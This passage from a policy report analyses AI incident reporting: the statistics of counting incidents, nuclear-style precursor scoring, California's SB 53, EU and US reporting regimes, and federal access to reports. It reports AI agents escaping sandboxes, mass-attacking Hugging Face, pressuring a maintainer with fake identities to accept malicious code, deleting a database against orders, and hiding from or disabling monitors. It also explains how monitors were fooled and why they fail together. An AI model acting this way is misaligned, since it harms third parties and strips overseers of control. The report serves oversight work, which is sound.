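1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6 + 2⁴/24) ≈ 5%

Even this overstates the evidence for an increase, because the office knows only that two reports arrived in the first year, not that the true rate was two. If the rate never changed, each of the seven reports was equally likely to fall in either year, and the second year would get at least five of them 23% of the time. The second year would need at least nine reports for the increase to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

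AI incidents probably also cluster, since one flaw in a sandbox can let several agents escape in the same month. Clustering makes yearly counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts. It is also unclear how to count a cluster. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and an office could defend counting the attack as one incident.

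### Why counts change when the danger doesn't

Reports also increase when companies get better at noticing incidents. Suppose a developer has five incidents every year but detects and reports only two. If it improves its monitoring and detects all five, it will report five, although its models are no more dangerous than before. Monitoring could improve considerably. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

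A change in the law has a similar effect. If California adopts Newsom's proposal to widen the definition of an incident, the count will rise in the first year even if the models' behavior doesn't change. The count could also fall without any improvement in safety if companies respond to Bonta's lawsuit by reading the definition more narrowly.

A larger number of incidents reduces the role of chance but leaves these other problems. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) examined posts on X containing screenshots or links to AI conversations. They found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system seemed to conceal what it was doing or pursue a goal its user didn't want. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, which is far too large an increase to be due to chance.

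They also checked whether people were just posting more about such behaviour. Posts that passed a first, loose screen for it rose by a factor of only 1.7, so greater interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But posts on X don't show how many agents people were running. If that number had grown fivefold, the same behaviour per agent would have produced about the same rise.

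The scoring adds some uncertainty too. A language model rated each post, and 516 of the 698 incidents got the lowest qualifying score. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the test was small. I think the rise justifies an investigation but doesn't reliably show how much worse the models had become.

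### When one report is enough

A single incident can still change an official's mind if it contradicts something she was confident about. Suppose she thinks it 90% likely that a developer is right to put the chance of an agent escaping at 1 in 1,000 a year. She gives the other 10% to a critic who puts it at 1 in 5. Then an agent escapes. She should now compare how well each estimate predicted the escape:

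- Developer's estimate: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- Critic's estimate: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The developer's share of the total is 0.0009/0.0209, so her confidence in its estimate should fall from 90% to about 4%. One report was enough to justify this drop because the developer had made a precise claim that the incident could contradict, while a rise from two reports to five left the office unsure whether anything had changed.

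Surprise is therefore a useful guide to which reports deserve attention. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's outside investigators gave the personal opinion that it was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Whether it will be the last is a guess. If the attack surprised someone who studies AI agents for a living, officials who had relied on similar expectations should probably revise them too.

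### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and estimates how close an event came to an accident. In 1978, a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse possible warning events more closely. After the accident at Three Mile Island, another inquiry called for systematic study of operating experience across the industry, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The resulting programme looks for *precursors*, which are events or faults that bring a reactor measurably closer to core damage.

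Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A reactor loses power from the grid. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 5% of the time, and a steam-driven pump that fails 2% of the time. The core suffers damage only if all three fail:

P(core damage | power loss) = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 in 20,000

Now suppose the first generator was already broken when the power went out. The second one starts, and nobody is hurt. To the public, this looks the same as any other power loss, but the sum is different:

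P(core damage | power loss and a broken generator) = 1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 in 1,000

The analysts treat the broken generator as a certain failure and assume the second one could also have failed, even though it worked that day.

Multiplying 5% by 5% also assumes that the generators fail independently. If they share a fuel tank, dirty fuel could stop both. If the second generator fails half the time when the first one does, the chance becomes 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,000, which is ten times the original figure.

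A fault can count as a precursor even if nothing else goes wrong. If the first generator stays broken for three months, and the chance of a power loss in that time is 1%, the fault adds 0.01 × (0.001 − 0.00005), or about 1 in 100,000, to the probability of core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the threshold for such a fault as 1 in a million. The agency calls an event or fault a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000 and includes it in its reports to Congress.

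Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. A first screening removed 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the remaining 24, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). They added a tenth precursor from an inspection, and the plant had filed no event report about it.

The results don't always match how alarming an event looks. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, a transformer fire burned for 41 minutes and the reactor shut down automatically. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold for this kind of event. A leaking gasket on a backup generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, which left the plant exposed for 195 days, met the threshold that applied to it.

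This scoring also shows that an official who looks only at the number of precursors could miss the most serious ones. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them made up about 65% of the total risk.

The agency still runs trend tests, and took the lack of a significant increase as a sign that its oversight was working. This is weak evidence for the most serious group of events, because two in ten years are too few for a test to detect much. The agency handled backup generators more sensibly. Although the ten-year trend wasn't statistically significant, it pointed out that sixteen generator failures in three years equalled the highest number in the programme's history.

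### Could anyone do this for an AI incident?

A recent near miss shows how a small number of reports might give early warning. The UK's AI Security Institute catalogued 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

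One person's judgement therefore stopped the code. For serious harm to follow, the maintainer would have had to give in, later checks would have had to miss the code, and somebody would have had to install it somewhere important. An analyst could ask experts to estimate each step. Suppose they answered:

| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer accepts the code | 2% | 30% |
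| Later checks miss it | 10% | 50% |
| The code then causes serious harm | 1% | 10% |
| **All three** | **1 in 50,000** | **about 1 in 67** |

The highest answer is 750 times the lowest, so the final probability is almost useless for deciding whether the incident passes a threshold. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, and they largely agree on how a reactor reaches core damage. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that experts dispute both the sequence of events and the numbers for catastrophic AI risks.

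The exercise would still be worth doing, because it shows the analyst what to find out next. In this example, the experts disagree most about the maintainer. Evaluators could put the same agent in a simulated project and see how often experienced reviewers accept its code. Unlike incident reports, these tests have a known number of attempts, so evaluators can calculate a failure rate.

Independence is probably the hardest part to assess. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which are the equivalent of an AI model's written reasoning.

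Three monitors that all read a model's written reasoning could fail together if the model learned to leave its plans out.

To score an AI incident, an official would need the developer to answer at least four questions:

- Which safeguards should have stopped the incident, and which of them failed?
- What finally stopped it, and how often does that safeguard work in tests?
- Do any of the safeguards depend on the same software, people or information?
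- How long had the weakness existed before anyone noticed?

Even a cooperative company may not give outsiders all of this. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. Their work did not cover earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation process (METR, 2026). Those earlier incidents could have been the precursors. METR now wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

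A simpler option is to grade incidents on a scale. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, places three incidents from the summer at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. Officials could apply such a scale within a day. But two incidents at the same level may differ greatly in how close they came to disaster, and an official would still have to ask about the safeguards to learn which came closer.

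### What California's filings leave out

Nuclear regulators can do this work partly because plants must report events that hurt nobody. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of an event that could have caused a fault in the backup system that removes leftover heat from a reactor. The plant must report it even if the system kept working and nobody needed it. Under a similar National Institutes of Health rule for biology laboratories, a spill that lets an organism escape containment is an incident even if it came nowhere near making anyone ill.

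California's definition excludes most events of this kind, and the state concluded that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet it. When a developer does have to report, none of the four required items covers the safeguards. Cal OES could receive a complete and truthful report without learning whether three safeguards had held or only one. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

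Internal-use risk summaries could give an earlier warning because they don't depend on anyone getting hurt. The best public evidence for this comes from a similar exercise, a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

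METR published this assessment in May, about seven weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It matches the attack only loosely, because OpenAI had started those agents itself for a test. METR hadn't predicted a particular attack or target, and one good warning doesn't show that such assessments are reliable. Still, the assessment gave readers a reason in May to ask OpenAI how it supervised large groups of agents, which no incident report could have done before July.

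Developers' own summaries may be less informative. METR had access to internal models and confidential information, while an official reading a summary sees only what the company chose to include, and SB 53 does not require the summary to contain any particular figures.

The most useful figures would be ones that change before an accident happens, such as the share of agent activity that monitors cover and the number of forbidden actions they block. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions each quarter, and the number of blocked actions rises from 30 to 120. That increase is far too large to be due to chance. The company might have improved its monitors, or its newest model might be attempting forbidden actions more often. An official could call the company and ask which it was before a forbidden action got past the monitors.

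The summaries would also make later incident reports more informative. If a company has told the state that its chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000, a single escape can discredit that estimate.

### What outside catalogues add

Researchers have begun to collect incidents that no law requires companies to report. Besides the posts from X, three large or detailed collections appeared in 2026: METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a registry that Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agent Incident Registry*, and the cases behind *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026).

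| Catalogue | What it contains | Where the incidents come from |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions | METR's own tests (18), public documents (24) and companies that shared them anonymously (2) |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 events involving AI agents, including weaknesses that researchers only demonstrated | Company disclosures, security notices, press reports and legal records, 2022 to 2026 |
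| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 695 failures in people's dealings with agents | Two public databases of AI incidents |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 cases of apparent concealment or unwanted goals | Posts on X, October 2025 to March 2026 |

These totals shouldn't be added together, because the definitions differ and some incidents probably appear more than once. Like the companies' own disclosures, the catalogues are a poor guide to which developer is most dangerous, because a company that publishes nothing can appear to have had no incidents. Of METR's 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post.

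Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of the records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, but that share rises to 40% when they leave out the ten largest sources. They warn against treating either figure as the risk of using an agent. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see these risks.

Their registry shows how hard precursor analysis would be with public information. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether the safeguards worked. A regulator with a duty or power to ask for this information could add a great deal, even if it received reports of far fewer incidents.

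The catalogues are better at showing which kinds of failure have happened. InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 safety tests, has an attacker plant instructions for the agent in every test. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. A developer that ran only InjecAgent would never test for this kind of failure, and one such incident is enough to show that the test is missing.

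A new kind of incident is also easy to recognise when there is a good record of earlier ones. In METR's 44 cases, no agent had effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR added that companies might have missed or withheld worse cases. OpenAI then disclosed in October that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. This single report removed the main reason for thinking that routine monitoring would be enough.

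### False alarms and missed warnings

An office that wanted to watch the number of reports would have to decide how many should trigger an investigation. Suppose the usual rate is two a year and the office wants to notice a rise to four.

| Reports that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm in a normal year | Chance of missing a doubling in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 24% |
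| 4 or more | 14% | 43% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 63% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 79% |

None of these thresholds is a good choice. If the office waits for five reports, it will probably miss the doubling. If it acts on three reports, in about one year out of three it will investigate when nothing unusual has happened.

Combining reports from every developer and including near misses would help a lot. Suppose the office then usually received 20 reports a year. If it investigated whenever the count reached 28, it would still have a false alarm in about 5% of normal years, but it would miss a doubling only about 2% of the time.

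This works only if the reports are comparable. California, New York and Illinois may each receive a report of the same incident, so officials would have to remove duplicates. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidate records to do this. The office would also need to look at each developer separately, because a combined total might not show that one company's incidents had tripled if everyone else's fell.

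The office should accept more false alarms when its response costs less. Suppose an inquiry costs $50,000 in staff time and might prevent an accident costing $1 billion. On cost alone, the inquiry is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the accident. Halting a model for two weeks at a cost of $10 million would need more than a 1 in 100 chance to be worthwhile. Officials should therefore open inquiries after quite weak signals but order a halt only after strong ones.

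Frequent false alarms also make people stop paying attention to the system. Sidhu and colleagues expect this balance to get harder for developers as monitoring systems produce more alerts. The usual solution is to start with a quick, lenient screen and closely examine only the reports that pass it. Nuclear analysts cut 165 reports to 24 before studying those 24 closely. With perhaps one filing a week, Cal OES wouldn't need such a screen.

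## What can an annual public summary reveal?

Only officials can analyse the filings in this way, because the states keep them confidential. Everyone else will have to rely on yearly summaries, and California's first is due on 1 January 2027. It could show a good deal about how Cal OES handles reports, but it will probably reveal much less about the incidents, because so few companies file reports that almost any detail could identify one of them.

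### What the laws require

SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce a yearly report "with anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The report doesn't have to cover internal-use risk summaries, so Cal OES could receive four a year from every large developer without mentioning them in it.

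The California Legislature didn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated". Cal OES might delete only the company's name, or every clue to its identity. A single incident can't be aggregated, so a cautious official could conclude that the law forbids describing incidents one by one. Developers that redact their published documents must describe what they removed and why, but Cal OES has no such duty. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the year was uneventful or the report was heavily edited.

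California's Attorney General must produce a parallel report on warnings from developers' employees while protecting those employees' confidentiality. The two reports could be a useful check on each other. If Cal OES counted no incidents and the Attorney General counted six warnings, legislators would have good reason to ask why, though some of the warnings might concern dangers that hadn't yet caused an incident.

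Both reports go to the Legislature and the Governor. SB 53 doesn't expressly require anyone to publish them, but it doesn't exempt them from public-records requests. The state's online register of agency reports has a space for a link to each Cal OES edition, so the public will probably be able to read them. In August 2026, the register (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed no report as filed. None seems to have appeared since, and none is overdue.

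New York's first report isn't due until January 2028, but it will cover more. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, DIGIT must include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety and any changes to the law it recommends. DIGIT could therefore describe in general terms what it has learned from developers' internal-use risk summaries.

### What stays secret

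California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request government documents, but SB 53 fully exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employees' reports, with no expiry date. The Legislature's concern for public safety is a good reason to withhold an account of an unfixed flaw, but a weak one for withholding a report about a model its developer retired years ago.

Under California law, an exemption generally allows an agency to refuse a records request but doesn't forbid it to release the document, so Cal OES might be able to publish an old incident report. The exemption covers what people submit, but not everything officials write afterwards. A journalist could therefore request Cal OES's review procedure or its log of reports received, although the office might find another exemption that applied.

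New York's exemption also covers any copies that DIGIT passes to other government bodies. In the sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate listed wider access to incident reports as one of the law's advantages over California's. Since the public can't request the reports, the wider access is presumably for other officials.

California's legislators could see more than the public does, because SB 53 lets Cal OES send them the incident reports themselves. A committee that doubted a summary could ask for the reports behind it, though SB 53 wouldn't require Cal OES to provide them.

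### Why it is hard to hide a developer's identity

Suppose only five large developers file in California. Call them Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. Cal OES removes their names and publishes this table for 2027:

| Incident | Quarter | Type | Internal use? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | April–June | Deception of the developer | Yes | An unreleased model hid forbidden actions from its monitors |
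| **2** | July–September | Loss of control causing injury | No | An agent disrupted a hospital's computers, injuring two patients |
| **3** | October–December | Deception of the developer | Yes | A model switched off its own monitoring |

The second incident is the easiest to identify. A local newspaper reported in August that Birch's agent had disrupted the hospital, so readers only need to match the two accounts.

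Release dates can help readers identify the company. Developers must publish the release date of each new frontier model, and only Alder released one in the second half of the year. It was very likely using that model internally between April and June. Most readers would therefore suspect Alder, though this isn't proof, since another company could have had an unreleased model that it later abandoned.

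The third incident has no obvious clue to which company reported it, but a reader who guessed at random among the five would be right one time in five. Dogwood and Elm, which filed nothing, have good reason to say so publicly. Once they do, only three companies remain.

Developers can learn more from the summary than other readers because they know what they filed. If Alder and Birch were the only companies with incidents in a given year, each could subtract its own count from the total to learn how many the other had.

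Readers may also blame the wrong company. If California's first summary lists one case of deception during internal use, many people will remember OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and assume the case was OpenAI's, even if another developer reported it.

Statistical agencies often deal with small groups by *suppressing* any count below a minimum, such as five. Every count in the table above, including the total, is below five, so under this rule Cal OES could publish only one sentence: "We reviewed fewer than five critical safety incidents in 2027." This would protect the developers quite well, but readers couldn't tell whether the year had included one near miss or four disasters.

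Cal OES would do better to remove the dates and keep the technical lesson. It could report, for example, that a model had been able to switch off monitoring software because the software ran on a machine the model controlled. Other developers could check for the same weakness, and nobody could use release dates to work out whose model it was. Cal OES could also combine several years of incidents so that fewer counts fell below the minimum, but the information would be older when published.

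### How Europe reports telecom failures

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, can publish detailed figures without naming companies because it has far more incidents to combine. Telecom operators report major incidents to their national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 188 incidents from 28 countries.

An incident's severity in *user hours* is the number of users affected multiplied by how long the incident lasted. Incidents rose by about 20% from 2023, but user hours lost fell by more than half, from 3.9 billion to 1.7 billion. A reader who saw only the number of incidents might have concluded that Europe's networks were getting worse.

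| Cause | Incidents | User hours lost | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System failures** | 113 | 548 million | 4.8 million |
| **Human errors** | 35 | 402 million | 11.5 million |
| **Natural events** | 25 | 605 million | 24.2 million |
| **Malicious actions** | 15 | 184 million | 12.3 million |

Natural events caused 13% of the incidents but about 35% of the lost user hours. Eight incidents involving floods accounted for 318 million lost user hours, which gives operators a good reason to move or protect equipment in places that flood.

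Cal OES could try something similar by counting agent-hours. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents over two and a half days, or at most 42,000 agent-hours. That figure would distinguish it from an incident in which one agent briefly visited a forbidden website. But agent-hours would be a poor measure of danger, because a single agent could copy a model's weights in much less time.

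ENISA's figures also show how combined data can mislead. *Incident Reporting* (2026), by Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, criticises the agency's wider incident statistics, which cover many industries. System failures had long outnumbered malicious actions, but in 2025 malicious actions suddenly overtook them. Readers couldn't tell whether attackers had become more active or new laws had changed which incidents were reported. Lendl concluded that the figures weren't fit for decision-making. He suggested plotting each country as a thin, unlabelled line. That might work for 27 countries, but it wouldn't hide the identities of five AI developers.

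Even plain errors are hard to trace in combined figures. In the data behind its public website, ENISA lists 34 minor incidents in 2019 with a total duration of 8.3 million hours, an average of about 28 years each. Somebody almost certainly entered a wrong number, but the total doesn't show where the error is.

### How the United States reports nuclear incidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes nearly the opposite approach. Each year it tells Congress about *abnormal occurrences*, incidents it considers significant for public health or safety, and it usually names the facilities. Its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026) lists nine for the 2025 fiscal year. Four were medical events, and none happened at a commercial nuclear power plant.

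An edited draft of that report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes each incident's consequences, cause and corrective action. In April 2025, for example, two workers at Curium, a company in Noblesville, Indiana, took a bucket of radioactive waste out of its shielded container, put it on the floor and kept working nearby for about 20 minutes. A colleague later found that the radiation at the bucket's surface was too strong for his instrument to measure. NRC inspectors identified six apparent violations, and Curium overhauled its work permits and improved its training.

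Other companies that handle radioactive waste can learn from this account, but they would learn almost nothing from an anonymous, aggregated summary, which would contain roughly "one breakdown in radiological controls".

The NRC also discloses its own mistakes. It did not recognise two radiation exposures from 2023 as possible abnormal occurrences until July 2025 and January 2026. It attributed one delay to an oversight by staff and the other to gaps in its procedures, and it now checks its database more often. Cal OES could disclose a similar delay without identifying any developer.

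The NRC doesn't always name the facility. In one case, New York's health department withheld a medical provider's name and location, citing state law, but the NRC still explained that radiation meant for one side of a patient's liver had also reached the other. New York has many medical providers, so the account doesn't reveal which one was responsible. A similar account of an AI incident would be much easier to trace because there are few frontier AI developers.

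### What a report of zero incidents would mean

California's first summary could well list no incidents, since the state concluded that even the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify. Yet *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, published by the Governor of California in November 2026, referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Both documents could be accurate, because the summary would include only incidents that qualify.

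A count of zero would mean only that Cal OES had reviewed no incident that met SB 53's definition. Developers might have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or decided that they didn't qualify. A report might also have arrived too late for Cal OES to review it. Even a complete and accurate count of zero could partly be luck, but it would be good evidence that the definition excludes most of the incidents that worry the Governor.

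The NRC's count of zero listed events at power plants is much more informative, because plants also report events that hurt nobody and inspectors look for problems themselves. Readers can therefore see that the NRC examined many lesser events and found none serious enough to list.

### What Cal OES could safely publish

Cal OES could make even a zero informative by publishing:

- how many reports it received from developers and the public, how many it reviewed, and how many it decided didn't qualify;
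- how many internal-use risk summaries it received, and how many were late;
- how long its reviews took, and how many led to further questions or a referral to the Attorney General;
- which kinds of safeguards failed or worked, once developers had fixed any weakness;
- incidents that were already public, with the developers' names, and whether SB 53 required a report;
- any changes in the law or in how it counted incidents.

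Most of this concerns Cal OES's own work, so it would reveal little about any model. Naming developers in public incidents shouldn't cause much difficulty. CalMatters, for example, named OpenAI and Anthropic in its coverage of the 2026 break-ins. The NRC has an appendix where it can describe incidents that didn't meet its criteria but attracted a lot of public attention.

Naming the developer in every incident would allow much closer scrutiny. Customers could compare companies, researchers could check whether a developer had followed its published framework, and other governments would benefit too. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote argues that California's experience can provide real-world evidence for federal policy, but outside researchers can't test that evidence from a few totals.

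The stronger argument against naming every developer is that headlines, like hostile questioning, would discourage reporting. A nuclear company that hides an incident risks having an inspector find it, but an AI developer could decide that a borderline incident didn't need to be reported. Before the state routinely names developers, it should therefore have some way to check what they leave out.

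Security is a good reason to delay publishing the details of an incident, but a weaker reason to keep them secret permanently. An account of how a model defeated its monitoring could help an attacker while other developers still use the same monitoring software. Most of them should have fixed the weakness two years later. California could then publish a full account that named the company, unless the developer showed that publication would still be dangerous. SB 53 currently requires Cal OES's annual summary to be anonymous, so legislators would need to authorise a separate publication or change the law.

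## When do reports reach security and intelligence agencies?

Officials elsewhere in government may see details that Cal OES has to leave out of its public summary. But a report filed with California, New York or Illinois normally reaches a federal security agency only if a state official decides to send it. No federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents, so federal agencies depend on those decisions, on voluntary agreements with the companies and on their own investigations.

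### What each office may pass on

Under SB 53, Cal OES and the Attorney General may each send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, the Legislature, the Governor or an appropriate state agency. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. These risks can weigh for or against sending a report. For example, an account of a dangerous software flaw could help a federal agency protect the public, but sending it creates another copy that an intruder might steal.

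The clause sets no deadline, and neither office has to tell the developer about the transfer. It refers to "the federal government" without limiting it to particular agencies, so Cal OES could lawfully send a report to any federal agency, including the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). SB 53 doesn't restrict what the recipient does with the report.

Some incidents could reach a federal agency without going through Cal OES. A developer whose agent was disrupting a hospital's life-support equipment might well alert the FBI under the 24-hour rule. Employees who handle catastrophic risk can also report directly to a federal authority.

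The transfer clause doesn't cover internal-use risk summaries, which SB 53 restricts to staff with a "specific need to know". But SB 53 doesn't say those staff must work for the state, and according to FindLaw, the Cal OES cybersecurity centre includes representatives of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. One of these representatives could argue that a summary of a model's hacking ability was relevant to her job. Cal OES could settle this in advance by listing who may open the summaries.

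California is adding another channel, with much tighter limits on who can receive the information. By 1 January 2027, the state must write a playbook for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats, which will be mandatory for some of its AI contractors. The law, as published on FindLaw, allows information shared this way to go only to approved state employees and contractors. Cal OES could therefore tell the FBI about a software flaw it learned of from an incident report, but perhaps not if it learned of the same flaw through the playbook.

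New York's DIGIT has more freedom to share, because it may pass on risk assessments as well as incident reports. WRFA reported that the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services is also helping to implement the RAISE Act. In Illinois, the state's homeland security office receives the reports itself.

### When federal reporting could replace California's

The clause that lets a federal reporting rule stand in for California's works in four steps:

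1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to California.
2. A developer tells Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The developer then satisfies California's incident reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks SB 53.
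4. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

This would spare developers from reporting the same event twice, but Cal OES might have no incidents to review or summarise. California's Attorney General could still sue a large developer for failing to report, but he would have to prove that the developer hadn't told a federal agency, and he might not be able to see that agency's files. Cal OES would still receive internal-use risk summaries, because a different section of the law requires them.

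No federal rule appears eligible for designation yet. If one is adopted, Cal OES "may" designate it but doesn't have to, so it could wait for a rule that gives the state copies of reports, as New York's statute already does.

Two clauses at the end of SB 53 could also keep incidents from the state. The law doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a model deceived its developer's monitors during classified testing, and the contract forbade the developer to discuss the results, the developer could argue that it wasn't allowed to tell Cal OES.

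### Europe's rule on secrecy

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code as well as public and national security interests. But it doesn't prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, and it doesn't override duties to provide information under criminal law. The Commission and member states can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under agreements that adequately protect it.

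The AI Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model on the European market remains covered even if an army also uses it, so its provider must still report serious incidents. Once a national authority has a report, the country's own law largely determines whether its intelligence service can read it, so access could differ between member states.

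### Washington's first attempt

The federal government once required AI developers to report to it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 later adopted. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. A bad test result could have given the government an early warning, but the order did not set up an incident reporting system.

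The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. It ran a pilot survey in 2024, and its export-control bureau proposed quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau finished the rule. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes the revocation as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation.

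The Biden White House said in January 2024 that it had used these powers to make developers report, but the department doesn't appear to have published what it learned or whether it acted on the information, so there is little evidence of whether the reports were useful. A duty that rests on an executive order can disappear quickly, as this one did, and California should consider that before giving up its own reports for federal ones.

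### What Washington receives now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

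By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards. Specialists from across government can take part in the evaluations, including in classified settings. Security agencies may therefore know how well a model can hack before any state receives a summary. The announcement mentions information sharing but no duty to report incidents.

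CAISI would be an obvious recipient for a report about a model's behaviour, but it has been unstable. It had no permanent legal basis as of May. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), and his predecessor had lasted four days. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A state that sent the center a technical report could no longer be sure that only technical staff would decide what to do with it.

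The NSA has a larger role under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The NSA's director sets the classified standard for which models are covered and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the director does both, nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but hadn't released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

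The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to a federal reporting duty. It will require companies in 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is supposed to help victims, look for trends and warn others. The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

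None of this is in force. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) together show that CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and two later targets. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

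Most reports under CIRCIA will come from victims. If it had applied in July, Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in, but it's unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report that its agents were responsible. CISA could therefore have learned about the attack without learning that an AI developer had caused it.

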